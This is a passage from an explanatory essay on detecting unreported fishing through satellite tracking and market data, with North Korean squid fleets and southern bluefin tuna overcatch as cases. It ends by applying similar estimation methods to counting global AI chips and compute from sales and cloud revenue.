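In Global Fishing Watch's *A 2020 Analysis*, Park repeated the analysis with images from 40 days of the 2020 season, plus daily night-time images and AIS tracks. He found about 700 vessels, 11% fewer than the year before. The estimated catch fell much further, to about 53,000 tonnes worth $170 million, because most of the fishing took place in the first half of the season. From September to November, normally the busiest months, he observed about half as many vessels as in earlier years.

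This difference between 11% and a half is the reason to count vessel-days as well as vessels. A boat that leaves in August and a boat that stays until December each count as one vessel. Global Fishing Watch later summarized the project without this distinction, reporting only that the number of vessels fell by about 50% in the year after the paper came out.

Park attributes the decline to the coronavirus and to increased satellite monitoring. The pandemic is probably the better explanation. The estimated fishing days of North Korea's own small boats in Russian waters also fell by nearly 95%, and media reports said that North Korea had forbidden fishers to go offshore. Paolo and colleagues found that dark fishing off the country's west coast dropped by 85% when North Korea closed its borders. The publicity may have helped, but it can't easily explain the fall in the west, because Park's paper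 dealt with the eastern waters.

Numbers were still low in 2021. An unpublished draft of the UN panel's report counted 428 foreign vessels in North Korean waters from April to June, against more than 1,500 in the same months of earlier years, according to SeafoodSource's *Chinese presence in North Korean waters is down, UN panel suggests*. Those earlier counts are higher than Park's 900, probably because they include the west coast, where Paolo and colleagues found most of the undisclosed fishing around North Korea. The west coast had the densest concentration of fishing vessels in the world from 2017 to 2019, at about 40 per 1,000 square kilometres, and the concentration peaked each May while China's own waters were closed to fishing. The squid catch rate would not apply to those boats unless they were also catching squid.

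Japanese reports of wooden boats drifting ashore provide a rare outside check on the satellite counts of small North Korean boats. Park and colleagues found about 3,000 of these boats fishing in Russian waters in 2018, using their faint lights in night-time images. Over the same years, Japan reported boats washing up either empty or carrying human remains. The number of these "ghost boats" rose and fell with the satellite counts and came close to zero in 2020. Because the Japanese reports are independent of the satellite counts, the match is good evidence that the images detected real changes in the fleet, though it does little to confirm the total of 3,000.

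### Whether the fishing was illegal

Park and colleagues describe the Chinese fishing as illegal, although satellite images don't show permits. Hanich and Seto argue that it was illegal with or without permits. If China and North Korea had not approved the boats, they were breaking one or both countries' laws. If either government had approved them, the approval violated the UN sanctions.

There is some evidence that North Korea approved the fishing. Park told the news site Eco-Business, in *Are Chinese ‘dark fleets’ illegally defying sanctions*, that South Korean inspectors had found boats carrying documents apparently issued by North Korean authorities. The UN panel estimated that North Korea earned $120 million from selling fishing rights in 2018, according to Marine Link. That seems too much for squid alone. If the two years' catch is split in proportion to the number of vessels each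 year, the 2018 squid was worth just under $200 million, and few boat owners would pay 60% of that for permission to fish. Unless one of the estimates is badly wrong, the sales probably covered other fishing as well, such as that of the west coast fleet.

The sanctions argument is weaker for 2017, because Hanich and Seto date the violation from September of that year and the squid season starts in May. A boat that fished in June 2017 with North Korea's permission did not breach the sanctions, and whether it broke Chinese law depends on its documents. The 2017 total of more than 900 vessels therefore probably includes some fishing that the argument does not cover.

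China has rejected the allegation, telling the panel that it had banned its vessels from fishing in North Korean waters and that some of the ships were working only off the Chinese coast. The satellite evidence doesn't rule out a ban, since unregistered boats could have ignored it. Some of the ships that member states had named may have stayed off the Chinese coast, but that can't explain the hundreds of trawlers in images of North Korean waters.

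### How many industrial vessels are missing from public tracking

Paolo and colleagues searched for untracked vessels around the world in 2 petabytes of satellite images from 2017 to 2021. They used neural networks to find vessels and separate fishing boats from other ships, then matched the results with 53 billion AIS positions. They classed vessels with no matching AIS position as "not publicly tracked". On average they detected about 63,300 vessels at any moment, and slightly under half were fishing vessels. Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21% to 30% of other ships.

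Radar shows that 70% of all detected fishing vessels are in Asia, whereas AIS data alone suggest that Europe and Asia do a similar amount of fishing. In the Mediterranean, radar shows roughly equal fishing activity in European and African waters, while AIS shows more than ten times as many fishing hours on the European side. An analyst who estimated catches from AIS fishing effort would miss most of the catch in places where official statistics also tend to be poor.

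The 72–76% covers only vessels that radar detected in the imaged waters, so it is not the share of the world's fishing vessels that are hiding, though people often quote it that way. The images covered a little more than 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, and left out much of the high seas, where boats tend to be larger and more of them have to carry AIS. The true share for all industrial fishing could therefore be lower. But radar often misses boats of around 15 to 25 metres, which are less likely to broadcast, so near the coasts the share could be higher.

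"Not publicly tracked" also covers several innocent situations:

- No rule requires the boat to broadcast. In the United States, for example, the AIS rule applies to vessels longer than 65 feet (about 20 metres), according to *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*.
- The boat broadcasts, but in waters where satellites receive the signals poorly.
- Shore stations receive the signal, but the government restricts the data.
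- The boat reports to its own government through VMS, which the public can't see.

China may be an important case of this, since its waters held nearly 30% of the fishing vessels on the map. Paolo and colleagues do not say how many of the untracked boats in those waters are visible to Chinese officials.

Vessels that don't broadcast AIS do seem to break the law more often. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* reports that only a handful of the few hundred vessels officially listed for illegal fishing broadcast AIS in 2020 and 2021. Of about 200 vessels with reported forced labour, only about a quarter did. But these figures don't show what share of untracked vessels break the law. The map implies that roughly 20,000 untracked industrial fishing vessels are at sea at any moment, so the few hundred listed vessels are a tiny part of them. Even if the lists leave out most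 offenders, switching off a transponder is weak evidence against any particular boat.

### Following distant-water fleets

Satellite tracking should be most useful for fleets that fish far from home, because their boats are large and few inspectors see them. The fleet off North Korea was about a third as large as China's whole distant-water fleet, according to Park. The best-known gathering of distant-water vessels is off Argentina, where hundreds of squid boats, many of them Chinese, work each year just outside the 200-mile limit. Their lamps are easy to find in night-time images.

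Detecting those boats doesn't establish that they are fishing illegally. No RFMO sets squid limits in that part of the high seas, so a boat can broadcast its position and fish there all season without breaking a catch limit. Such fishing may be unregulated, but it is illegal only if the boat enters Argentina's zone without permission or breaks its flag state's rules. Tracks also don't show whether the catch is unreported, because that depends on what the flag state does with the logbooks.

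The southern bluefin commission (CCSBT) tried comparing tracks with reported catches directly. For its *Southern Bluefin Tuna IUU Risk Assessment*, Trygg Mat Tracking, which studies the identity and ownership of fishing vessels, looked for boats that might have caught the species without authorisation in 2017. It narrowed 20,375 AIS identity numbers in waters where southern bluefin live to 1,389 that might belong to fishing or refrigerated cargo vessels. It found 167 fishing vessels that the CCSBT had not authorised, more than half of them flying Taiwan's flag.

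All but one of the tuna longliners in this count were authorised by the RFMO that manages other tuna in the same waters. They could have been fishing legally for albacore or bigeye, with the same hooks and at the same speed as a boat targeting southern bluefin. Most arrived between mid-April and the end of August, when the Indian Ocean tuna fleet normally moves south.

The analysts then laid the tracks over the catches that members had reported in each 5° by 5° square of ocean. They looked for boats in places where the legal explanation was less convincing, such as squares next to heavy reported catches of southern bluefin, and four areas stood out. In one, southeast of South Africa, two unauthorised vessels were operating in November and December, when most of the tuna fleet had gone north. One flew the flag of Seychelles, and the other was stateless or of unknown flag. The four areas are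 reasonable places to send an inspector, but the analysis can't estimate the unreported catch in tonnes because the tracks don't show which species the boats caught.

The analysts generally excluded boats that sent no identity details and most cases where two boats seemed to share one identity number, because they could not work out who was doing what. Crews catching southern bluefin illegally have good reason to do both, so the method was likely to miss them.

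Vessel tracks are easier to use alongside landing records than in place of them. *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, a study of a protected area off the northeastern United States, combines fishing locations from Global Fishing Watch with the weight of each species from landing statistics. Where landing records are unreliable, this method doesn't work and an analyst has to go back to a borrowed catch rate.

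Matching boats by size is one way to choose a better rate, and it would have helped in the North Korean case. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) describes software that estimates a ship's position, type and gross tonnage from radar images. Training such software is difficult partly because no large public set of radar images lists each ship's tonnage. Better size estimates would let an analyst compare a dark trawler with reporting trawlers of the same size, but the analyst would still need to know what the dark trawler was fishing for and how many fish were there.

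## Deciding what a gap means and who caused it

Market sales, customs records, reconstructions and satellite images all give an investigator a number that may differ from the reported catch. To get from that difference to a finding about what people did, the investigator has to:

1. Rule out mismatches of unit, year, species and fleet.
2. Apply the method to years when nobody had a reason to cheat. The gap should be close to zero.
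3. Check whether the gap changed when the incentive to cheat changed.
4. List the explanations that could produce the gap, including innocent ones and ones that blame somebody else.
5. Work out what each explanation predicts in data that played no part in the estimate, and look at those data.

Polacheck and Davies did most of this for southern bluefin tuna in 2008, although their main aim was to warn scientists who use Japanese logbooks to study other tuna species.

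Even careful researchers make mistakes with units, and these can create false gaps. One paper's table lists 165 Japanese longliners that, according to its notes, each reported catching more than 100 tonnes of southern bluefin in 2004. That would total at least 16,500 tonnes, but Japan reported no more than 6,647 tonnes in any year from 2000 to 2004. The table almost certainly counts boats that caught more than 100 fish. Anyone who took it literally would find a gap of about 10,000 tonnes, close to the yearly overcatch that the market panel estimated.

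### Years without a reason to cheat

The years 1984 to 1988 can serve as a control, because Japan's quota did not yet limit its boats. In those years the gap was −3% or 7% of Japan's reported catch, compared with more than 100% from 1990.

Polacheck and Davies identify the weakness as the share of fish that bypassed the wholesale markets. The table shows how the gap changes if that share was larger than the panel assumed.

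| Share sold through the wholesale markets | Gap, 1984–1988 | A later gap of 100% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (panel) | −3% or 7% | 100% |
| 75% | 10% or 21% | 127% |
| 61% | 35% or 49% | 179% |

(This is arithmetic from the published percentages. It ignores exports and supposes that the panel used 85% for the 1980s too.)

If the bottom row is right, boats hid fish amounting to at least a third of their reported catch while they were free to report everything. Either they had another motive, such as tax, or the method overestimates. But sales per reported tonne roughly double around 1990 in all three rows, because a constant error multiplies the estimates before and after the jump by the same factor.

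The jump could be false only if an input to the estimate changed when the quota did, most likely the shares of farmed and foreign fish in the markets. Japan used much higher shares for 2008. If those had already applied in the 1990s, they would erase a gap of 100% and reduce one of 200% to about 44%. Nobody has published counts from those years, so higher shares could still explain the smaller gaps. But to create a false jump, farmed and foreign fish would have had to take over much of the market within a year or two.

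The incentive changed again when Japan's new controls took effect in April 2006. With the panel's values, the gap for that year was about 2,600 or 3,500 tonnes, down from about 8,500 tonnes a year from 1985 to 2005. Because the controls applied only to Japanese boats, the fall suggests that those boats had been catching much of the fish.

However, the gap seems to have been falling before the new rules. Kurota, Butterworth and Sakai (2006), in *SBT Stock Assessment and Projection under Overcatch Scenarios Using the Operating Model*, got a more optimistic forecast when they extended the gap's 2003–2005 trend than when they held the gap at its 2005 level. Japan also made it a crime to trade in illegal fish, which could have discouraged sales of other fleets' fish too.

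### Three ways to hide the fish, and a fourth suspect

Polacheck and Davies consider three ways in which Japanese boats could have caught the missing tuna:

- Authorised boats fished in season and logged only part of their southern bluefin.
- Boats fished on closed grounds or out of season, and falsified the position, the catch or both.
- Boats fished where Japan allowed them to, outside the regulated bluefin grounds, and logged southern bluefin as another species.

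A fourth possibility is that other countries' boats caught the fish.

Under-reporting in season could explain the gap only if the true catch rates were two to three times the logged ones in some years, and observers would have noticed that. Australia had observers on Japanese boats in its waters from 1979 to 1997, and New Zealand did the same in its own waters from 1990 to 2006. From 1991 to 1994, observers from Australia, Japan and New Zealand also sailed on boats on the high seas.

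Polacheck and Davies compared catch rates in the same month and the same 5° square of ocean. Boats without observers logged about the same rates as boats with observers, and the observers' own figures were, if anything, slightly lower than those in the logbooks.

Skippers in Australian waters are unlikely to have fished badly on purpose while an observer was aboard, for instance by choosing a poor spot or bait, because observers usually covered at least a fifth of the fishing and inspectors checked the freezers before and after. In New Zealand waters, nearly every boat carried an observer in later years, yet catch rates were no higher than those the fleet logged nearby. Skippers would also have been unlikely to pay for access to either country's waters if they could catch two or three times as much on the high seas.

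This is good evidence against large-scale under-reporting in season from 1991 to 1994. It is weaker for later years, because the high-seas observer data stop in 1994.

**Fishing out of season.** Polacheck and Davies calculated what share of the registered southern bluefin fleet's vessel-days (boats multiplied by days in the year) fell within the official seasons. It was never more than 36%, though for seven of the years they had to assume how many boats went to each ground. The fleet therefore could have fished illegally during at least 64% of its time, or about 230 days a year for each boat.

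An invented catch rate shows how little of that time it would have needed. Suppose that 200 boats each set 3,000 hooks a day, caught 3 southern bluefin per 1,000 hooks, and the fish weighed 60 kg each:

- 3 × 3 × 60 kg = 540 kg per boat per day
- 8,500 tonnes ÷ 0.54 = about 15,700 boat-days
- 15,700 ÷ 200 = about 79 days for each boat

The calculation shows only that the boats had the opportunity. Boats also spend days in port and in transit, and skippers logged much of the remaining time as fishing for tropical tunas. But the surveillance flight of December 1996 found 40 Japanese boats on a closed ground, so some skippers evidently used the opportunity. Nobody knows how many did so in other years.

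**Logging another species.** The most suspicious place for this is the commission's Area 2, in the eastern Indian Ocean, where southern bluefin gather before spawning. In some years of the early 1960s, Japanese boats reported taking more than 75% of their southern bluefin there. In 1971 the Japanese industry voluntarily stopped fishing for the species in much of the area from December to March, but the government never formally closed it to tuna longliners. Reported catch rates of southern bluefin then stayed low.

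After the quota began to limit the fleet in 1989, the number of longline sets that boats reported in Area 2 rose sharply. Polacheck and Davies used three catch rates to calculate how many sets it would have taken to catch all the missing tuna, then compared those numbers with the sets reported there. From 1989 to 1995, the increase could explain a large part of the unreported catch. For later years, how much the reported sets could explain depends on the catch rate, though they consider those sets enough to have caught all or much of the missing tuna.

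An innocent explanation is that a boat whose bluefin season had closed could reasonably have gone to Area 2 to catch bigeye, which also live there. But the rise in the reported southern bluefin catch rate there in 2005 fits concealment better. Australia took its market analysis to the commission that year, and skippers may have begun to log fish they had previously hidden. The rise could also just reflect one good year of fishing.

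A market review of bigeye could test this. If skippers logged southern bluefin as bigeye, Japan's markets should have sold less bigeye than the boats logged, by about the tonnage of the missing southern bluefin. If the skippers left the fish out of the logbooks, bigeye sales should match the logged catch. Polacheck and Davies call for market reviews of other species, but they note that the missing southern bluefin is small compared with total catches of bigeye and yellowfin. The method's errors could easily hide a shortfall of that size.

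**Other countries' boats.** Polacheck and Davies knew of no reports of substantial fishing on the main grounds by fleets outside the commission's current members. This does not rule out the Korean and Taiwanese fleets, because Korea and Taiwan were taking part in the commission by 2008 but not when the gap opened. The 1996 flight had also seen Korean boats. The timing of the gap does not settle whether other countries' fleets caused it, because complaints about fleets outside the quota arrangement also began in the early 1990s.

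Scientists now try to estimate this catch directly. *Estimates of unreported SBT catch by CCSBT non-cooperating non-member states* (Edwards and Hoyle, 2023) combines non-members' fishing effort, as recorded by other tuna RFMOs, with modelled catch rates. Its estimates cover 2007 to 2020, so they don't show who caught the fish in the 1990s.

### How much proof it takes to name a fleet

The evidence that Japanese boats caught a large part of the missing tuna is strong. It includes the flight, Japan's admission for 2005, the industry's acknowledgement in 2007 and a jump in the gap when Japan's quota tightened. None of it shows how to divide the total between Japan and anyone else.

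The proof required depends on how the finding will be used. Showing that somebody took the fish is enough to warn that a stock is in danger. Correcting the scientific data requires knowing roughly which fleet took them, because fleets catch fish of different sizes. Taking quota away from one country should require more, such as tags, inspected landings or sightings that tie particular boats to the fish. Off North Korea, for example, coast guard sightings did more than satellite images to link the boats to China.

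The southern bluefin commission did not keep these decisions separate. In *Overview of Options for Dealing with Revised Estimates of Catch and CPUE*, a paper for the July 2006 meeting in Canberra, Penney, Parma and Kennedy (2006) asked the commissioners which fisheries to assign the unreported catch to, and in what proportions. They asked partly because they lacked information, as the reviews were confidential. But the request also left a factual question to governments whose quotas were at stake. Three months later, the same governments cut only Japan's quota.

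Polacheck and Davies want stock scientists to insist on independent checks, such as observers, video cameras and port sampling, and to state in advance what the data are for, but not to act as enforcers. In 2012 Polacheck proposed minimum standards for verifying catch, effort and landings, and a reform of the burden of proof in the RFMOs' scientific bodies. The burden of proof matters because an official catch figure normally stands until the members agree to change it, and a member under suspicion can refuse. If a country instead had to show that somebody independent had checked its figures, refusing would no longer protect it. One objection is that poorer countries would struggle to pay for the checks.

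### What the missing fish did to the science

The commission's scientists judge the size of the stock partly from an index based on Japanese longliners' catch per unit effort (CPUE). As Penney and colleagues explain, unreported catch does not make this index wrong if other boats caught it, because the logged hooks still match the logged fish. But if the logged hooks also caught the unreported fish, the index is too low.

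The error in the logged catch rate therefore depends on S, the share of the unreported catch that came from logged hooks. In the simplest version, the true catch rate equals the logged rate × (1 + S × unreported catch ÷ reported catch).

| S | Unreported catch equals reported catch | Unreported catch is twice reported catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.00 |
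| 75% | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 3.00 |

If the number of fish stayed constant but skippers began reporting only half the catch from their logged hooks, the index would fall by half and suggest a collapse. If they later reported their full catch, it would double and suggest a recovery.

The scientists considered an S of 25% to 75% most realistic, according to Polacheck and Davies. They rejected 100% because it implied catch rates like those of the 1970s, which conflicted with most other signs of the stock's condition. They thought zero unlikely but could not rule it out. The observer data suggest a value near the bottom of the range, at least for 1991 to 1994, because an S of 50% would have meant true catch rates at least 1.5 times the logged ones.

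Kurota and colleagues showed in 2006 how much depended on this number. They ran the commission's stock model under different assumptions and projected the stock with a catch of 14,925 tonnes a year, the official level at the time.

| Assumption | Spawning stock in 2006 (t) | Share of the unfished level | Spawning stock in 2032, relative to 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unreported catch | 60,000 | 8% | 0 |
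| Unreported catch, S = 0 | 110,000 | 10% | 0.72 |
| Unreported catch, S = 50% | 162,000 | 13% | 1.07 |
| Unreported catch, S = 100% | 298,000 | 17% | 1.29 |

(The lower three rows use the panel's Case 2 and the largest overcatch the scientists considered for Australia's farms.)

The same catch leads to extinction in the top row and growth in the bottom one. Adding hidden catch makes the stock look larger because a population that survived such heavy fishing must have had more fish to begin with. Two of the three researchers worked for Japan's fisheries research institute, and Japan had an interest in the stock looking healthier, but the direction of the effect follows from the model's logic.

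The advice for the next few years depended much less on S. To keep the spawning stock in 2014 at its 2004 level, the total catch had to fall to about 6,000 tonnes if there had been no unreported catch, and to about 10,000 tonnes in nearly all the scenarios that included unreported catch. Few young fish had survived in 2000 and 2001, so a decline was coming in any case. Under the October 2006 agreement, members expected to catch just under 11,530 tonnes, which was more than either figure.

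By 2009 the scientists had settled on a base case of S = 25% with the panel's Case 1, according to Kurota, Sakai and Butterworth (2009), *Examination of the SBT operating model to inform conditioning and projection specifications*. The model fitted the index poorly at S = 50% and 75%, which is some further evidence for a low value. The estimated spawning stock ranged from about 46,000 tonnes at S = 0 to 91,000 at S = 75%, or 5% to 7% of the unfished level.

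They also tried leaving out the index after 1992, when most of the doubtful logbooks were written. In that run, the stock was at about 2% of its unfished level and disappeared by 2022 under the catch limit of the time. The choice of S therefore mattered less than whether to use the logbooks. The other data pointed to a worse decline than the logbooks did, so the index may have understated the decline, whereas hidden fish would make the index overstate it.

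Later assessments still include the panel's estimates. *The assessment of stock status in 2020* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2020) estimated the stock's capacity to reproduce at 20% of its unfished level. Switching to Case 2 lowered the estimate to 19%, as did setting S to 50%. Because 50% was tested as an alternative, the main models presumably still used 25%. *The southern bluefin tuna stock assessment in 2023* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2023) estimated 23% with either case and no longer listed S among its tests.

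The old dispute matters less now partly because the scientists have data that don't come from logbooks. In gene tagging, they take DNA from two-year-old fish, release the fish, and look for the same DNA in fish sampled a year later. In 2016 they released 2,952 fish, and 20 of the 15,390 fish they sampled in 2017 matched. If the released fish had mixed evenly with the rest, there were about 2.27 million two-year-olds in 2016 (2,952 × 15,390 ÷ 20). The scientists also count parents, offspring and half-siblings among sampled fish, since close relatives turn up more often in a small population. Leaving out these family matches lowered the 2020 result from 20% to 16%, a much larger change than the one from S.

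Catch rates still help determine the quotas. A technical group of the CCSBT (2025) called the catch-rate index a key input to the procedure that sets them, and worried about how the index estimates catch rates in areas where nobody fished. According to the CCSBT, the scientists in 2026 found the index for 2025 so high that they declared "exceptional circumstances". They kept their recommended limit of 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029, an increase of 3,000 tonnes, because catch rates were rising and they judged the risk to the stock low. A rising index is reassuring only if skippers log the same share of their catch each year, and Japan's tags and landing inspections are the main reason to believe they now do.

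## Counting AI compute from chip sales and cloud revenue

An analyst can estimate the world's stock of AI computing power from sales, much as the 2006 panel estimated a tuna catch from auction sales. The goods in this case are AI accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Developers use them to train AI models and to run the finished models for users.

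Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry. Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium chips for their own data centres. AMD competes with Nvidia, and Huawei and Cambricon sell mainly in China.

A few companies buy most of the chips. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users, own almost none. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), they rent computing power from cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the specialist provider CoreWeave.

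Chip sales are fairly easy to follow because most of the sellers are listed companies that report revenue every quarter. With no quota to stay under, they have little reason to hide a sale. Analysts estimate what the accounts leave out, such as prices and each customer's share. Epoch AI's count makes little use of customs records, which exposed the excess Russian salmon in Japan.

### From revenue to chips

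Fish markets publish tonnes, but chip companies mostly publish dollars, so the analyst first has to divide by a price:

Chips sold = revenue × share of revenue from that chip ÷ average price

In the year to January 2024, Nvidia earned $38.9 billion from what it calls compute, mainly chips and some of the servers around them. Most of this came from the H100, its leading chip at the time. With rounded inputs from Epoch AI, the calculation is:

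- $38.9 billion × 97% = $37.7 billion, without software and cloud services
- $37.7 billion × 80% = $30.2 billion from the H100
- $30.2 billion ÷ $30,700 = about 980,000 chips

Epoch AI's table, which uses a separate share for each quarter, gives about 1.05 million chips for the same twelve months. The estimate depends more on the price than on the share. Reported prices for 2023 ranged from about $27,000 to $35,000, which would give between 860,000 and 1.12 million chips.

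To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed by an H100's, which is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. An 8-bit operation uses short, imprecise numbers. A chip from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, counts as about 2.5 H100e.

Nvidia has provided a rare check on this method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. But Huang counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell chip separately, so the second figure represents 3 million chips.

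Epoch AI's revenue model estimated 4.3 million older chips, 7% too many, and 2.54 million newer ones, 15% too few. In H100e, its total was 10.7 million, about 7% below Nvidia's 11.6 million.

Adding the other makers brings the total to about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, more than half of them in that year. Nvidia's disclosure supports the largest part of this total. The ranges for particular chips and quarters are much wider, typically a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure.

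### From chips to operations

The number of operations that the chips perform in a year is:

Operations = chips in service × peak speed × seconds × utilisation

As a rough estimate, suppose 10 million chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 35% of that speed for a year (about 31.5 million seconds). Together they would perform 10^7 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 × 0.35, or about 1.1 × 10^29 operations.

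These round inputs fit 2025 well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips in operation at the end of that year at about 16 million H100e, assuming chips enter use one quarter after sale. The stock roughly tripled during the year. If it grew at a constant rate, its average over the year was about 61% of the year-end figure, or 9.7 million H100e.

The speed of 10^15 operations per second is close to an H100's peak for 16-bit operations, which take about twice as long as 8-bit operations because they use longer numbers. So the world's AI chips performed about 1.1 × 10^29 16-bit operations in 2025. Counting 8-bit operations gives about 2.1 × 10^29 for the same chips. Comparing a 16-bit count with an 8-bit count can create a false gap of a factor of two. Comparing the product weight of fish with their whole weight is a similar mistake.

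The stock kept growing, so the yearly rate at the end of 2025 was already about 1.7 × 10^29. If it has kept tripling each year, it will have more than doubled by October 2026.

The weakest number is the 35% utilisation, an assumption that cannot be tested with the chip counts. Epoch AI does not estimate utilisation. It is the share of hours when a chip is working multiplied by the share of peak speed the chip reaches while working. If chips work 80% of the time at 44% of peak speed, utilisation is 35%. Working chips run below peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

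### From cloud revenue to chip-hours

Renting leaves a separate trail of money. A cloud company charges for chips by the hour, so its revenue, or a customer's bill, can be turned into hours:

Chip-hours = revenue ÷ price per chip-hour

Operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × share of peak speed while rented

Anthropic at the end of 2024 is a good example because Epoch AI publishes every input. The press had reported Anthropic's cloud bills as $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. Spending was rising quickly, so the institute estimated the rate at the turn of the year, about $3.58 billion a year. It assumed a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour:

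- $3.58 billion ÷ $1.95 = 1.84 billion chip-hours a year
- 1.84 billion ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 209,000 H100e
- 1.84 billion × 3,600 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 44% = about 2.9 × 10^27 operations a year

(The last line is in 16-bit operations and uses the illustrative 44% from above.)

The calculation leaves out the 80% because revenue comes only from paid hours. But a developer on a long contract also pays for hours when its chips are idle, so even the 44% may be too high for that developer.

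Price is the main difficulty in estimating compute hours from cloud revenue. In August 2025, three-year contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, and prices have since risen by about 30%, according to Epoch AI. Dividing this year's revenue by last year's price would therefore overstate the hours by about 30%.

Prices in individual deals differ much more. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips. These are presumably Blackwells, or about 280,000 H100e in total, which makes the price $4.50 per H100e-hour. An analyst who assumed $1.40 would conclude that Google had rented about 900,000 H100e, more than three times the real amount.

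### The fishing corrections, applied to chips

Each complication in the tuna estimate has a rough counterpart here.

| Correction | For tuna | For AI chips | Current size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion factor | Product weight to whole weight, 1.15 | Each chip type to H100e | 0.26 (Cambricon's Siyuan 590) to about 2.5 (Blackwell) |
| Double counting | Fish that dealers auction again, 4% or 12% of sales | Chips or hours that several firms sell on | None if only the designer's sales count; up to 72% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue in a cloud count |
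| Off-market sales | Fish that bypass the auctions, 15% or more | Chips that their owners use themselves | Nearly all of Meta's 2.3 million H100e and about half of Google's 5 million |
| Lag | About a year from catch to sale | Half a quarter to two quarters from sale to use | 4 to 8 million of the 20 million H100e sold |
| Unrecorded supply | Fish missing from the official figures | Smuggled chips, Chinese chips and small makers | 0.3 to 1.6 million H100e smuggled in 2024–2025; about 0.56 million made in China in 2025; under 10% of the world's stock from makers outside the count |

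Converting chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by their rated speed is less reliable than converting gutted fish to live weight. Fish lose a fairly predictable share of their weight in gutting, but chips differ in memory and software as well as speed, so one type may do more useful work per H100e than another. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the limit. It is less reliable for running finished models, which often depends more on memory.

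Nvidia often sells chips to server makers such as Dell, which sell complete servers to cloud companies, which rent them to developers. Adding Dell's revenue to Nvidia's would count the same chips twice. Counting only Nvidia's sales avoids this.

Like the tuna sellers who buy back their own fish, Nvidia rents back some of the chips it has sold. It runs a small cloud service mostly on these chips and includes the income in its compute revenue, so some compute is counted twice. The error would be small even if uncorrected, because Nvidia's software and cloud services together earned only about $2 billion in 2024, when its compute revenue was about $100 billion.

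Cloud revenue is much more prone to double counting. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, or about $3.7 billion. If Microsoft rented all the chips it got from CoreWeave to its own customers, the same hours would appear in both companies' revenue. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by listing each chip under the company that operates it, regardless of who rents it.

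Chips can also be counted twice when developers' totals are added up, like a tuna counted at Yaizu and again in Tokyo. SpaceX's two Colossus data centres near Memphis held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, but SpaceX had rented one of them, with about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Epoch AI has to subtract those chips from the total for SpaceX's own AI laboratory to avoid counting them for both companies.

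**Off-market sales.** A total based on cloud revenue would miss chips that a company buys for its own use, because they produce no rental income. Google says that about half of its AI computing power serves its cloud business, and some of that runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Meta uses most of its chips for its own AI models and for choosing the posts and advertisements people see.

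Sales data can include custom chips if an outside supplier reports its revenue. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. Custom chips brought in about 65% of that, or $13 billion, of which Google probably accounted for $12 billion.

Converting this to a number of chips is harder because Google and Broadcom don't publish a price per chip. Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the newest TPU in the data, while outside analysts suggested prices from $8,000 to $13,000.

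Amazon's chips were even harder to count. The institute estimated from satellite images and company statements that about a million Trainium2 chips were working at two sites built for Anthropic. It then had to guess the share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips that were at those sites (70% to 85%) and the share of all Trainium2 chips that Anthropic used (60% to 90%).

This has the same weakness as the tuna formula, which divides by two uncertain market shares. The model's result was 1.9 million chips, and the first published figure was 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The first published figure was about 1.8 times the disclosed number, although the error was only about 4% of the world's stock, measured in H100e.

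**Lag.** Delivered chips have to go into servers and then into a data centre with enough power. CoreWeave once took about three months to install them but had cut this to weeks by late 2025. In early 2025, many Blackwell systems stood unused for months because their racks overheated.

Sales are growing so fast that even a short lag between sale and use makes a large difference to the count of working chips. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were working if the lag was one quarter and about 12 million if it was two. The date of a published total also matters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a cumulative total of more than 15 million, which is close to the later estimate for September 2025 but well below the one for December.

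Using one typical lag for every chip can also be misleading. If two-thirds of new chips wait a year and the rest go straight into use, a uniform one-year delay leaves out the third already in use. The tuna analysts avoided this by spreading each catch over three years of sales, but they had tags showing when fish were caught. Nobody has published a comparable sample for chips.

Nvidia's accounts don't include domestic Chinese chips, so the count needs a separate estimate for them. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI uses about 800,000, or 530,000 H100 equivalents, and suggests that the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China.

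Cambricon is better documented because its annual report gives the number of chips it sold. Excluding small chips for other uses leaves about 110,000, equivalent to 29,000 H100e. Huawei and Cambricon together supplied roughly 5% of the computing power sold worldwide in 2025, so a large error in the Huawei estimate would distort China's share but barely change the world total.

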